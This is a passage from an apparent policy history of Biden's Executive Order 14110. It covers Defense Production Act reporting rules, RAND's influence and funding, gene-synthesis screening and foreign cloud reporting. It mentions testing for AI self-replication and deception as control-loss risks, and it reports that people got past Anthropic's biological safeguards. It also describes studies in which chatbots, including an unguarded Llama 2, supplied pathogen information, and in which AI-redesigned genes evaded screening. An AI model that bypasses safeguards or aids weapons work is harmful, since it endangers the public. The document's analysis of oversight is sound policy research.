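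The interim list includes self-replication, which the definition in section 3(k) omits, but it leaves out deception and covers only one kind of weapon where the definition covers four. A drafter working from a single list of dangers would probably have used it in both places. The mismatch suggests that the definition draws more on the July paper and the interim list more on the commitments. If so, both texts brought concern about losing control of AI into the order, the paper through deception and the commitments through self-replication.

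People in the AI risk community noticed the item on self-replication when it first appeared. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported testing for self-replication, along with biological and cyber risks, and hoped that the commitments would lead to binding rules. Three months later, a presidential order required companies to report the results of such tests.

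### Red-teaming guidance from NIST

Section 4.1 gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write guidelines to help developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, red-team their systems. The guidelines did not cover AI used as part of national security systems. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI, focusing on abilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. With the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, it was to help provide testbeds, which are controlled facilities for trying out AI systems.

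NIST cannot compel companies to follow its guidance, but section 4.2 required them to report the results of tests based on that guidance once it was ready. NIST could therefore influence which dangers the government learned about, though developers could still release models that did badly on the tests.

The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The tools had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities, meaning those the next models might have. The White House text also directed the department to consult outside evaluators, a group that included ARC, as appropriate.

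These clauses resemble requests that RAND's Matheny made in June, when he asked Congress to fund research on general methods for evaluating AI before deployment and to make sure that NIST had the resources for its AI work. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because NIST was the obvious agency for the job and the order couldn't grant the request for resources. The instruction to prepare for abilities that did not yet exist is slightly better evidence, because people worried about catastrophe were unusually concerned with the next generation of models.

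### Why the drafters used the Defense Production Act

For the reporting duty, the drafters needed a law that let the president demand information from private companies. The Defense Production Act has three surviving parts. Title I lets the president put some contracts ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. Title III lets the president use subsidies and purchases to expand production. Title VII includes various other powers, among them section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence.

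The order does not specify which section it relies on. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified it as section 705 in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a LawAI legal analysis, based on the order's reference to "information, reports, or records" and remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Commerce Department later confirmed this.

Section 705 had practical advantages. It does not require a declared emergency. An order that Obama signed in 2012 had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security used it to survey industries that matter to defence. The bureau also runs export controls, so it was familiar with AI chips. Federal courts can enforce the Act. The bureau treats survey answers as confidential, which mattered to companies that had to describe their training plans and security.

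Researchers with ties to the later White House group had discussed using the Act for AI in 2021, though the first to do so were doubtful. In *AI Policy Levers* (March 2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues ranked ten federal powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. They put the Act eighth and wrote that it was hard to imagine "why and how" the government would apply it. The uses they could imagine were making special chips and recruiting researchers. Saif Khan, who later joined the White House staff, was a co-author, and the acknowledgements include Matheny.

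*A DPA for the 21st Century*, a CSET policy brief from April 2021 (Baker, 2021), came much closer to what the order did. Baker argued that the government could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and forecast "pending breakout moments". He predicted "challenge and controversy" if officials used section 705 on commercial AI companies, and urged officials to debate its limits before a crisis.

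Matheny had run CSET until the month before the brief came out, and two years later he recommended the Act to the Senate for the same purpose. This is one plausible path from the think-tank paper to the order. Another is through White House lawyers, who already knew the Act well because Trump and Biden had both used it during the pandemic, and Biden had also used it during a baby formula shortage. The survey power was less familiar, at least in connection with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security had last published a survey of the American AI industry in 1994.

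### Whether the order stretched the Act

Mehra's legal objection is that section 705 allows the president to collect information only for the Act's own purposes, chiefly making sure that goods and services are available for national defence. Earlier presidents had generally used the Act to secure supplies such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and many of the feared dangers had not yet appeared. Mehra thinks the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation, which is not one of the Act's purposes.

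Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to conclude that Congress has handed over a decision of great economic or political importance unless it has done so clearly. Preparing the reports might have required specialist staff and delayed products, though Mehra has no figures for the cost.

The objection has some historical support. When George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Bullock and colleagues doubt most of the arguments against the order, but they too call its use of section 705 aggressive by historical standards. Past surveys recorded an industry's condition at one time, but the order required reports indefinitely.

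Mehra's case relies partly on the wrong clauses. To show that the reporting rules dealt with general social harms, Mehra quotes passages from sections 1 and 2 about fraud, bias and labels for AI-made content. Those sections set out the aims of the whole order, while the reporting rules in section 4.2 concern matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Mehra also accepts that a president could make AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries if the order tied the demand to specific threats, which is close to what section 4.2(a) did.

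Bullock and colleagues reply that the information needs, at most, to be relevant to national defence, which Congress has defined to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also argue that a law about production can cover safety, because testing is part of making any sophisticated product. In 2018 the bureau used section 705 to study suppliers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and devoted more than ten pages of its report to their spending on physical and digital security.

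The Commerce Department gave its own defence in September 2024, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule for regular reports. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and they will need the most capable models to remain competitive.
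2. The government therefore has to know how many American companies can build such models, in case it needs to encourage more.
3. It has to know whether the models are reliable, because an unpredictable one could cause a fatal accident in military use.
4. It has to know whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them.
5. It also has to prepare for adversaries and terrorists who use the models themselves, so it needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

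The last step is the most strained. People who test whether a model can copy itself are usually worried about losing control of it, but the department had to justify the test partly as a way to decide whether the defence industry needed investment. Still, section 705 is worded broadly, and the government probably had the better argument that it could demand these reports, though its case for demanding them indefinitely was weaker.

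No court settled whether a president could compel such disclosures. In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster had expected attention to turn quickly to that question, and Republican officials and some industry groups publicly challenged the order's legality. But nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The precedent still mattered in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all. It also noted that the two cases were very different, since Biden had used the Act to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act.

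### Cruz's claim about RAND's six recommendations

In September 2024 Cruz sent Matheny a Senate Commerce Committee letter demanding details of RAND's role in the order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. That official, Alstott, had testified 41 days before Biden signed the order. Cruz supported the claim only with a footnote in which he told readers to compare the testimony with the order. The table compares the order with the six recommendations as Alstott gave them.

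| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters must report them, secure them and verify who is running very large computations | Owners report each cluster's existence, location and capacity; identity checks cover only foreign cloud customers | Reporting only, for the most part |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers report how they protect them | Weakened to a reporting duty |
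| Independent assessors must review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers share their own test results; the order gives nobody power to hold back a model | Mostly not |
| Government creates a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | No equivalent in the reporting rules | No |
| Sellers of gene synthesis and synthesis machines must verify their customers | Officials write a framework that encourages sellers to screen customers | Weakened |
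| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length | Researchers with federal funding must buy from companies that screen | In part |

The biggest difference is in independent assessment. Alstott wanted a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during it and a rigorous review before release. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the government can refuse permission. Under the order, officials could read a report that a model helped people make biological weapons, but section 4.2 gave them no power to stop the model's release.

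The safe harbour, a legal protection for people who follow certain rules, is missing altogether. AI companies might want one before admitting to problems, because a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use the admission against them, and before cooperating with competitors, because antitrust authorities could treat that as collusion. The nearest thing in the July commitments is the companies' promise to the White House to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. That promise came with no legal protection. The confidentiality rules in section 705 cover what a company tells the government but not what it tells its competitors.

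Section 708 of the same Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could protect companies that share information about dangerous abilities, or even agree to pause or limit the growth of their training runs. The reporting rules don't use it. One reason may be that the order's principle on competition calls for "stopping unlawful collusion", so an exemption for the largest AI companies would have been awkward.

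Cruz was therefore only partly right that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. It took up five in some form, adopted none in full and left out the safe harbour. That is still a substantial overlap, but White House staff had been drafting for months by the time Alstott testified, so he may have recommended some things he knew or guessed they were already considering. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence that RAND had the reporting idea early.

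### What the AI risk community did not get

The most important proposal that the order left out was licensing, which would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Muehlhauser had favoured licences in April 2023. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one option, but warned against overregulation. Alstott's plan for holding back unsafe models would have had much the same effect as licensing.

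The order doesn't require licences largely because it relies on section 705, which lets the government demand information but not withhold permission. Bullock and colleagues considered whether Title I could go further. In theory, the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. They called this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thought it unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. They concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly require new legislation, and that a president should not normally create one without Congress. The absence of licences is therefore weak evidence about what White House officials wanted.

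Anderljung and colleagues had also proposed several measures short of licensing. They wanted outside experts to examine models, developers to base release decisions on risk assessments, and risks to be reassessed when important information emerged after release. They also suggested protection for whistleblowers and an authority that could penalise companies for breaking safety standards. The reporting rules contain none of these measures. Matheny had wanted the government to research controls built into AI chips that would stop anyone from developing large models without security safeguards, and the rules omit this idea too.

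The order prepared for stronger rules. Section 4.4 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, release and use of models that could help people make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. Reports under section 4.2 would have given officials evidence for such rules, one of the uses Mehra considered outside the Act's purpose.

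## Biological weapons, gene synthesis and foreign cloud customers

The government could learn from AI developers' reports that a model was able to help someone make a pathogen, but the reports could not stop that person from making it. Section 4.4 of the order therefore also dealt with a later step, obtaining the DNA. Two further clauses in section 4.2 dealt with foreign developers who might train a powerful model on rented American computers. Officials had been working on both problems before ChatGPT came out.

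### Two studies and a condition on research money

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI might help defend against them. The department had to consult AI companies and outside evaluators and tell the president which types of model posed a risk.

The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study also had to address whether training AI on the government's own pathogen data would be dangerous. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the government owns or helps fund some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures.

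The National Academies reported in March 2025 that existing AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus. That September, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a California biology institute, announced that they had used AI to design working genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. This made the Academies' finding about new viruses out of date, although a virus that infects people is harder to design.

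The most practical measure concerned synthetic nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that companies make to order. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Under the White House text, NIST also had to work with the industry on technical specifications, and Homeland Security had to stress-test the screening and report on it every year.

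Placing conditions on research funding was the obvious way to influence DNA sellers, since the president had no general law to use against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of pathogens and toxins. A funding condition applies to universities and, through them, to suppliers that want their business. It doesn't cover a private buyer who uses a supplier with no such customers.

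### How suppliers screen an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T. Screening software compares it with a database of "sequences of concern" from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier's staff have to find out who the customer is and what the material is for, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

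Federal guidance extends these checks beyond the first sale. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends verifying each recipient of such material and keeping records of every transfer. It also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, check sequences before printing, because otherwise no supplier would see the order.

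The minimum length for screening matters because people can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. A buyer could divide a dangerous sequence among several companies, none of which would see the whole. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls this split ordering. If suppliers screen everything of 200 letters or more, a buyer would need at least 38 pieces to order a small viral genome of 7,500 letters without being screened. Lowering the minimum to 50 letters would raise that to at least 154 pieces, which means more assembly work and more chances for mistakes.

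Lower limits also produce more false alarms, which someone has to investigate. The main problem is that related organisms share genes, so a short piece of a dangerous bacterium may be identical to a piece of a harmless one. Chance matches are less of a problem, since there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 letters.

### Biosecurity work from before the AI debate

Gene-synthesis screening is about two decades older than the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins the history of screening in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene-synthesis companies formed consortia to share methods. In 2007 Gerald Epstein, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy and two colleagues published an influential set of options for governing the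 technology, including screening. The Sloan Foundation, which had no particular interest in AI catastrophe, paid for that work.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2020 it asked for comments on revising the guidance. It published a draft in April 2022 and finished the revision on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the order.

| Date | Text | Minimum length screened | Force |
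|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| September 2023 | Alstott's testimony | 50 base pairs, as an example | Proposed requirement for all orders |
| October 2023 | Revised health department guidance | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | None given | Condition of federal research funding |
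| April 2024 | OSTP framework | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
| November 2026 | National screening policy | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal research funding, with penalties |

A base pair is one letter of double-stranded DNA and its partner, so the units are equivalent here. Alstott proposed 50 to the Senate less than a month before the health department published the same figure. But the department had been revising its guidance for three years, and the order doesn't mention a length. It told OSTP to draw on existing guidance, which is more likely how 50 reached the framework. The match with RAND's figure is therefore weak evidence that RAND supplied it.

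By 2023 it was hard to separate traditional biosecurity from work that donors funded to reduce catastrophic risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, founded in 1998, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit founded in 2001, both worked on biological weapons long before Open Philanthropy began funding them. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million in 2017. In 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed a common global system for DNA screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is more clearly part of the catastrophic-risk effort. His laboratory also received Open Philanthropy money, and he helped found SecureDNA, which offers DNA suppliers free software that screens sequences as short as 30 letters.

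While Matheny directed IARPA, the agency started Fun GCAT, a programme to develop better screening software for recognising dangerous genes. He and Alstott, whose IARPA portfolio included biosecurity, had reasons to favour screening apart from the AI debate.

The AI risk community did not originate the DNA screening policy, though its main funder had supported several of the policy's advocates. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as turning voluntary guidance into a funding requirement. The revised guidance would have appeared without an AI order, but worry about AI gave officials a quicker way to make researchers follow it than they otherwise had.

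### Did AI help people make pathogens?

In February 2023, RAND's president was still presenting synthetic biology and AI as separate dangers. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) warned that synthetic biology could let a small group build viruses able to kill many millions, but his examples of AI dangers were cyber weapons and disinformation. By September, Alstott was telling the Senate that existing AI models could help nonstate actors conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics.

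Two experiments by Esvelt's group encouraged this view. In June the group described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic, outlined how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. In October the group reported that a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed gave volunteers most of the information needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Neither experiment had a comparison group using only a search engine, so neither could measure how much the AI added.

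Other specialists doubted that the AI models of the day added much to the risk. Bill Drexel of CNAS, a Washington think tank, discussed the order with Schneider in *AI Executive Order*, an interview published that week. He called biosecurity "the preeminent AI safety challenge" but said the models only sped up what a person could already do with the internet, and introduced mistakes. Drexel was more concerned about future biological design tools, which might create more precise pathogens or help people evade screening.

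RAND's own experiment later supported the doubters. In January 2024, RAND reported no statistically significant difference in viability between the simulated attack plans of teams that used a language model and those of teams that used only the internet. Alstott's claim in September had been stronger than RAND's evidence supported. The order was more careful, saying that AI "could" substantially increase the risk of misuse.

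Models have improved greatly since then. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop and acquire biological weapons.

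AI models did less to improve laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, which was not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could have been chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 might help more.

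Evidence of misuse outside experiments is also ambiguous. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, but it described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

Researchers have also tested whether AI can defeat DNA screening by rewriting a dangerous gene so that it still works but no longer resembles anything in the database. A Microsoft-led team showed in 2025 that screening software missed many redesigned genes, and its makers issued patches. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four patched tools on redesigned genes cut into fragments. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the others. Good software can therefore handle the shorter limit, at least against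 the design methods tested.

### The 10^23 threshold for biological models

Concern about design tools also explains the order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They can be useful at a far smaller size, so none of them would have reached the 10^26 threshold.

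The order doesn't explain the choice of 10^23, and Alstott's recommendations contain no separate figure for biology. The number does fit officials' approach to general models. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, leading biological models such as Meta's ESM2-15B had used 10^22 operations or more. The next power of ten would exempt most existing models and cover their successors. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and either a drafter inside the government or an adviser outside it could have proposed the figure.

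Epoch AI found only one model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It had 100 billion weights and trained on a trillion protein tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23

That is six times the threshold. But the model's developers were Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap Research, and they had finished training it in June 2023. The Commerce Department therefore had little prospect of making them report it, even though it was the only model above the threshold.

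American models were not far behind. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the compute used to train the largest was growing eight- to tenfold a year. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler still listed only one model above 10^23 operations, but the American company EvolutionaryScale had just announced ESM3, which took about 10^24. The Arc Institute released Evo 2, which took even more compute, in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

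The word "primarily" left a gap in the rule. Meta's Galactica-120B was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on biological databases, but most of its data was text, so the rule probably didn't cover it. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model using 10^25 operations could train on every known protein sequence, about seven billion, and still not count as primarily biological.

The lower threshold also gave small developers less protection. At prices where a training run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, a run of 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The requirement that a model have tens of billions of weights may have protected some small developers, but only if the Commerce Department applied it to biological models.

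### Gene-synthesis rules from 2024 to 2026

OSTP published its screening framework on 29 April 2024, two days after the order's deadline. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that it applied to benchtop synthesis machines as well as DNA and RNA. Suppliers could simply attest that they complied. The funding conditions were due to start in late April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order.

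On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues write that this canceled the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. Yet Trump's order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, repeating three adjectives from Biden's order in the same sequence. Its drafters evidently kept this wording from section 4.4 while replacing the resulting policy. In July the administration's AI Action Plan also named screening as a safeguard against biological risks from AI.

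The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter system than Biden's:

- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
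- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training company CITI Program. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

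Esvelt welcomed the policy but said an attacker could still order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different companies, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in the journal Science. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy doesn't require anyone to replace the benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

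Private laboratories and individuals remain outside the rules, as they were under Biden, and covering them would take legislation. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would cover every company selling to American customers. Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

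DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes this to security concerns in both parties, and to companies that want screening to be legally required. Responsible suppliers pay costs that less careful competitors avoid, so they would benefit from a rule that applied to everyone. Few AI developers had a similar commercial reason to want reporting rules. The 2026 policy also puts its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on AI developers.

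### Reports on foreign cloud customers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) applied to American companies that rent out computing power, which the order called providers of "Infrastructure as a Service". A foreign developer that could not buy advanced chips might still rent them. The Commerce Department had 90 days to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer using their machines to train a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Each report had to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run.

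Many customers rent through foreign resellers, so American companies would have to stop supplying any reseller that did not pass on the same information. Under section 4.2(d), resellers also had to verify the identity of every foreign account holder, whether or not the customer was training AI. They had to record customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from.

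That list would help an investigator trace a hacker, and it comes almost unchanged from Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, then abandoning the servers before investigators arrived. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September but had not proposed a rule when Biden signed his order. Section 4.2(d) of Biden's order extended the planned checks to resellers, and officials could have written it without any interest in AI.

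The reports on training runs in section 4.2(c) were new. Alstott had asked in September for know-your-customer checks on anyone running a very large computation, and in October Egan and Heim proposed a scheme modelled on banks' checks for money laundering. The order shares their central idea that a cloud company can see a large training run and tell the government who is behind it. Egan and Heim published too late to have prompted the drafting, though officials may have known their argument earlier.

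The team behind the 2022 chip controls had its own reason to want these reports, because those controls restricted the sale of chips to China but not their remote use. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS told Schneider that the government had held back cloud measures from its latest export-control update, and that collecting data could prepare it for explicit restrictions later. Section 4.2(c) therefore served both to compete with China and to prevent catastrophe, and readers cannot tell from its text which aim mattered more to the drafters.

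Biden's legal basis was the national emergency that Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015, so the reports had to concern models useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". But the interim test covered any model, regardless of its hacking ability, that exceeded the general compute threshold and was trained on a cluster large enough to be reportable itself.

A foreign training run fell under the interim definition only if it met both conditions, whereas an American developer had to report any model above the compute threshold, regardless of the machines used to train it. A foreign customer could therefore have stayed outside the definition by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

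## RAND's drafts and the dispute about them

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House drafts for the order. This was more direct evidence of influence than any similarity in wording. The report also started a long argument about who had paid for the advice, in which critics often treated RAND's access to officials as proof of misconduct.

### Politico's report

Brendan Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a RAND staff meeting, published the story on 15 December, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Three days later, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it for Politico's own newsletter in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. According to the newsletter, RAND employees who had come from the Biden administration shaped parts of the order, while colleagues at the recorded meeting voiced concern about RAND's AI work. Some feared that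 RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy since taking Open Philanthropy's money.

Senator Ted Cruz, citing Politico, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that RAND's senior information scientist, Alstott, and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter. Liberty Nation, a commentary site, quotes an unnamed AI researcher who told Politico that RAND was an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions, rather than simply helping officials carry out their own priorities.

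These claims are not equally well supported:

| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's analysis informed the order | Matheny in October 2023; a RAND spokesperson in 2025 | Strong, since RAND accepts it |
| RAND made the initial recommendations for some provisions | A RAND spokesperson, as Cruz reports the statement | Fairly strong, but second-hand |
| RAND staff supplied substantial drafts, especially for section 4 | Politico, as Cruz reports it | Moderate; one news organisation |
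| Some RAND staff doubted its objectivity | Politico's recording and reporting | Strong on the worry, but not proof that it was justified |
| RAND ran an "influence operation" | One unnamed researcher | An opinion about RAND's conduct |
| RAND drafted "the final documents" | A news site's summary of Politico | Weak; nobody else reports it |

The last claim comes from DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Later writers also made the story sound more certain than it was. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, for example, describes the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND.

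Neither Cruz nor Schreckinger quotes the drafts. Section 4 contained 27 tasks, on subjects from gene synthesis to labels for AI-made images, so knowing that RAND worked on the section is not enough to tell which clauses it wrote. Agencies and White House lawyers could also have changed whatever RAND sent. The report that RAND sent drafts makes it more likely that the reporting rules came from RAND, but does not prove it.

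### Matheny's remark and the "no role" statement

At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and an important executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Almost two years later, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI agenda* quoted a RAND spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson added that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis to inform the order, at policymakers' request.

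The two statements are compatible, because Matheny was talking about RAND's work and the spokesperson was talking about Matheny's own. Cruz went further than the quoted remark when he wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order. Matheny spoke of informing the order, and he did so at an internal meeting.

Still, "no role" is true only in a narrow sense. Matheny had publicly urged the Senate to require reports under the Defense Production Act six months before the order required them, and he ran RAND, whose staff were advising the drafters. He may never have worked on the text, but his ideas could easily have reached the people who wrote it.

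RAND has also varied its emphasis on who took the initiative. According to Cruz, a spokesperson in 2023 described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 the spokesperson stressed that officials had asked for help. Both can be true, since an official may ask an open question and get a policy proposal in reply. But an adviser who proposes a policy has more influence than one who checks the technical details of someone else's proposal.

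On 19 April 2023, the day Matheny recommended reporting rules to the Senate, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. According to Bordelon's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the email included a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott claimed to have shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not final.

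The email also shows that Alstott was at RAND by April, months before his Senate testimony. The order did not require licences, so it was weaker than the policy he had been promoting to Congress. This is evidence against the idea that RAND dictated the order.

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts

Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND that year for work on emerging technology. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* dates the first, of $5.5 million, to April, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* dates the second, of $10.5 million, to October. Matheny could spend both at his discretion. He put the first into a technology policy training programme and a research fund meant to inform policymakers about technology and security. According to Open Philanthropy, the second also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

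Press totals vary because of a separate gift for biosecurity. Cruz's $16 million is the sum of the April and October gifts. The "more than $15 million" in earlier reports combines the April gift with $10 million for biosecurity that Bordelon dated to May. Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which may be the same gift after an increase.

| 2023 | Gifts to RAND | Work on AI policy |
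|---|---|---|
| March | None reported | Matheny testifies on AI hardware |
| April | $5.5 million | Matheny proposes reporting rules; Alstott circulates his licensing plan |
| May | $10 million for biosecurity, as Bordelon reported | White House starts negotiating with AI companies |
| Summer | None reported | Officials draft the order |
| September | None reported | Alstott testifies; Anthropic names Matheny as a trustee |
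| October | $10.5 million | Biden settles the text and signs it |

The October gift came too late to have paid for drafting that summer, although RAND may have known it was coming. The April gift could have paid for some of it, since advising policymakers was one of its purposes. But Matheny had testified in March, and by 19 April Alstott had written a detailed plan and shown it around Congress. Their opinions therefore probably did not come from the money, though it may have paid for more staff and time.

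RAND has not said publicly which budget paid for the staff who worked on the order. RAND does much of its work under federal contracts, so taxpayers may have paid for some of the work on the order. Knowing who paid would settle part of the dispute, because advising the government with a donor's money raises different questions from doing work the government ordered.

Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift partly because it admired Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Matheny had discretion over the money, so Open Philanthropy did not choose RAND's projects. It had little need to, because it already knew his priorities. Luke Muehlhauser recommended both gifts. He published a list of AI policy ideas in the month of the first gift, while he was on Anthropic's board.

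### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in Washington. In 2021 it invited applications for a fellowship on emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology. Most fellows would train part-time for about eight weeks and then find a host: a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Open Philanthropy named OSTP as a possible host. Placements lasted six or twelve months and could be renewed once.

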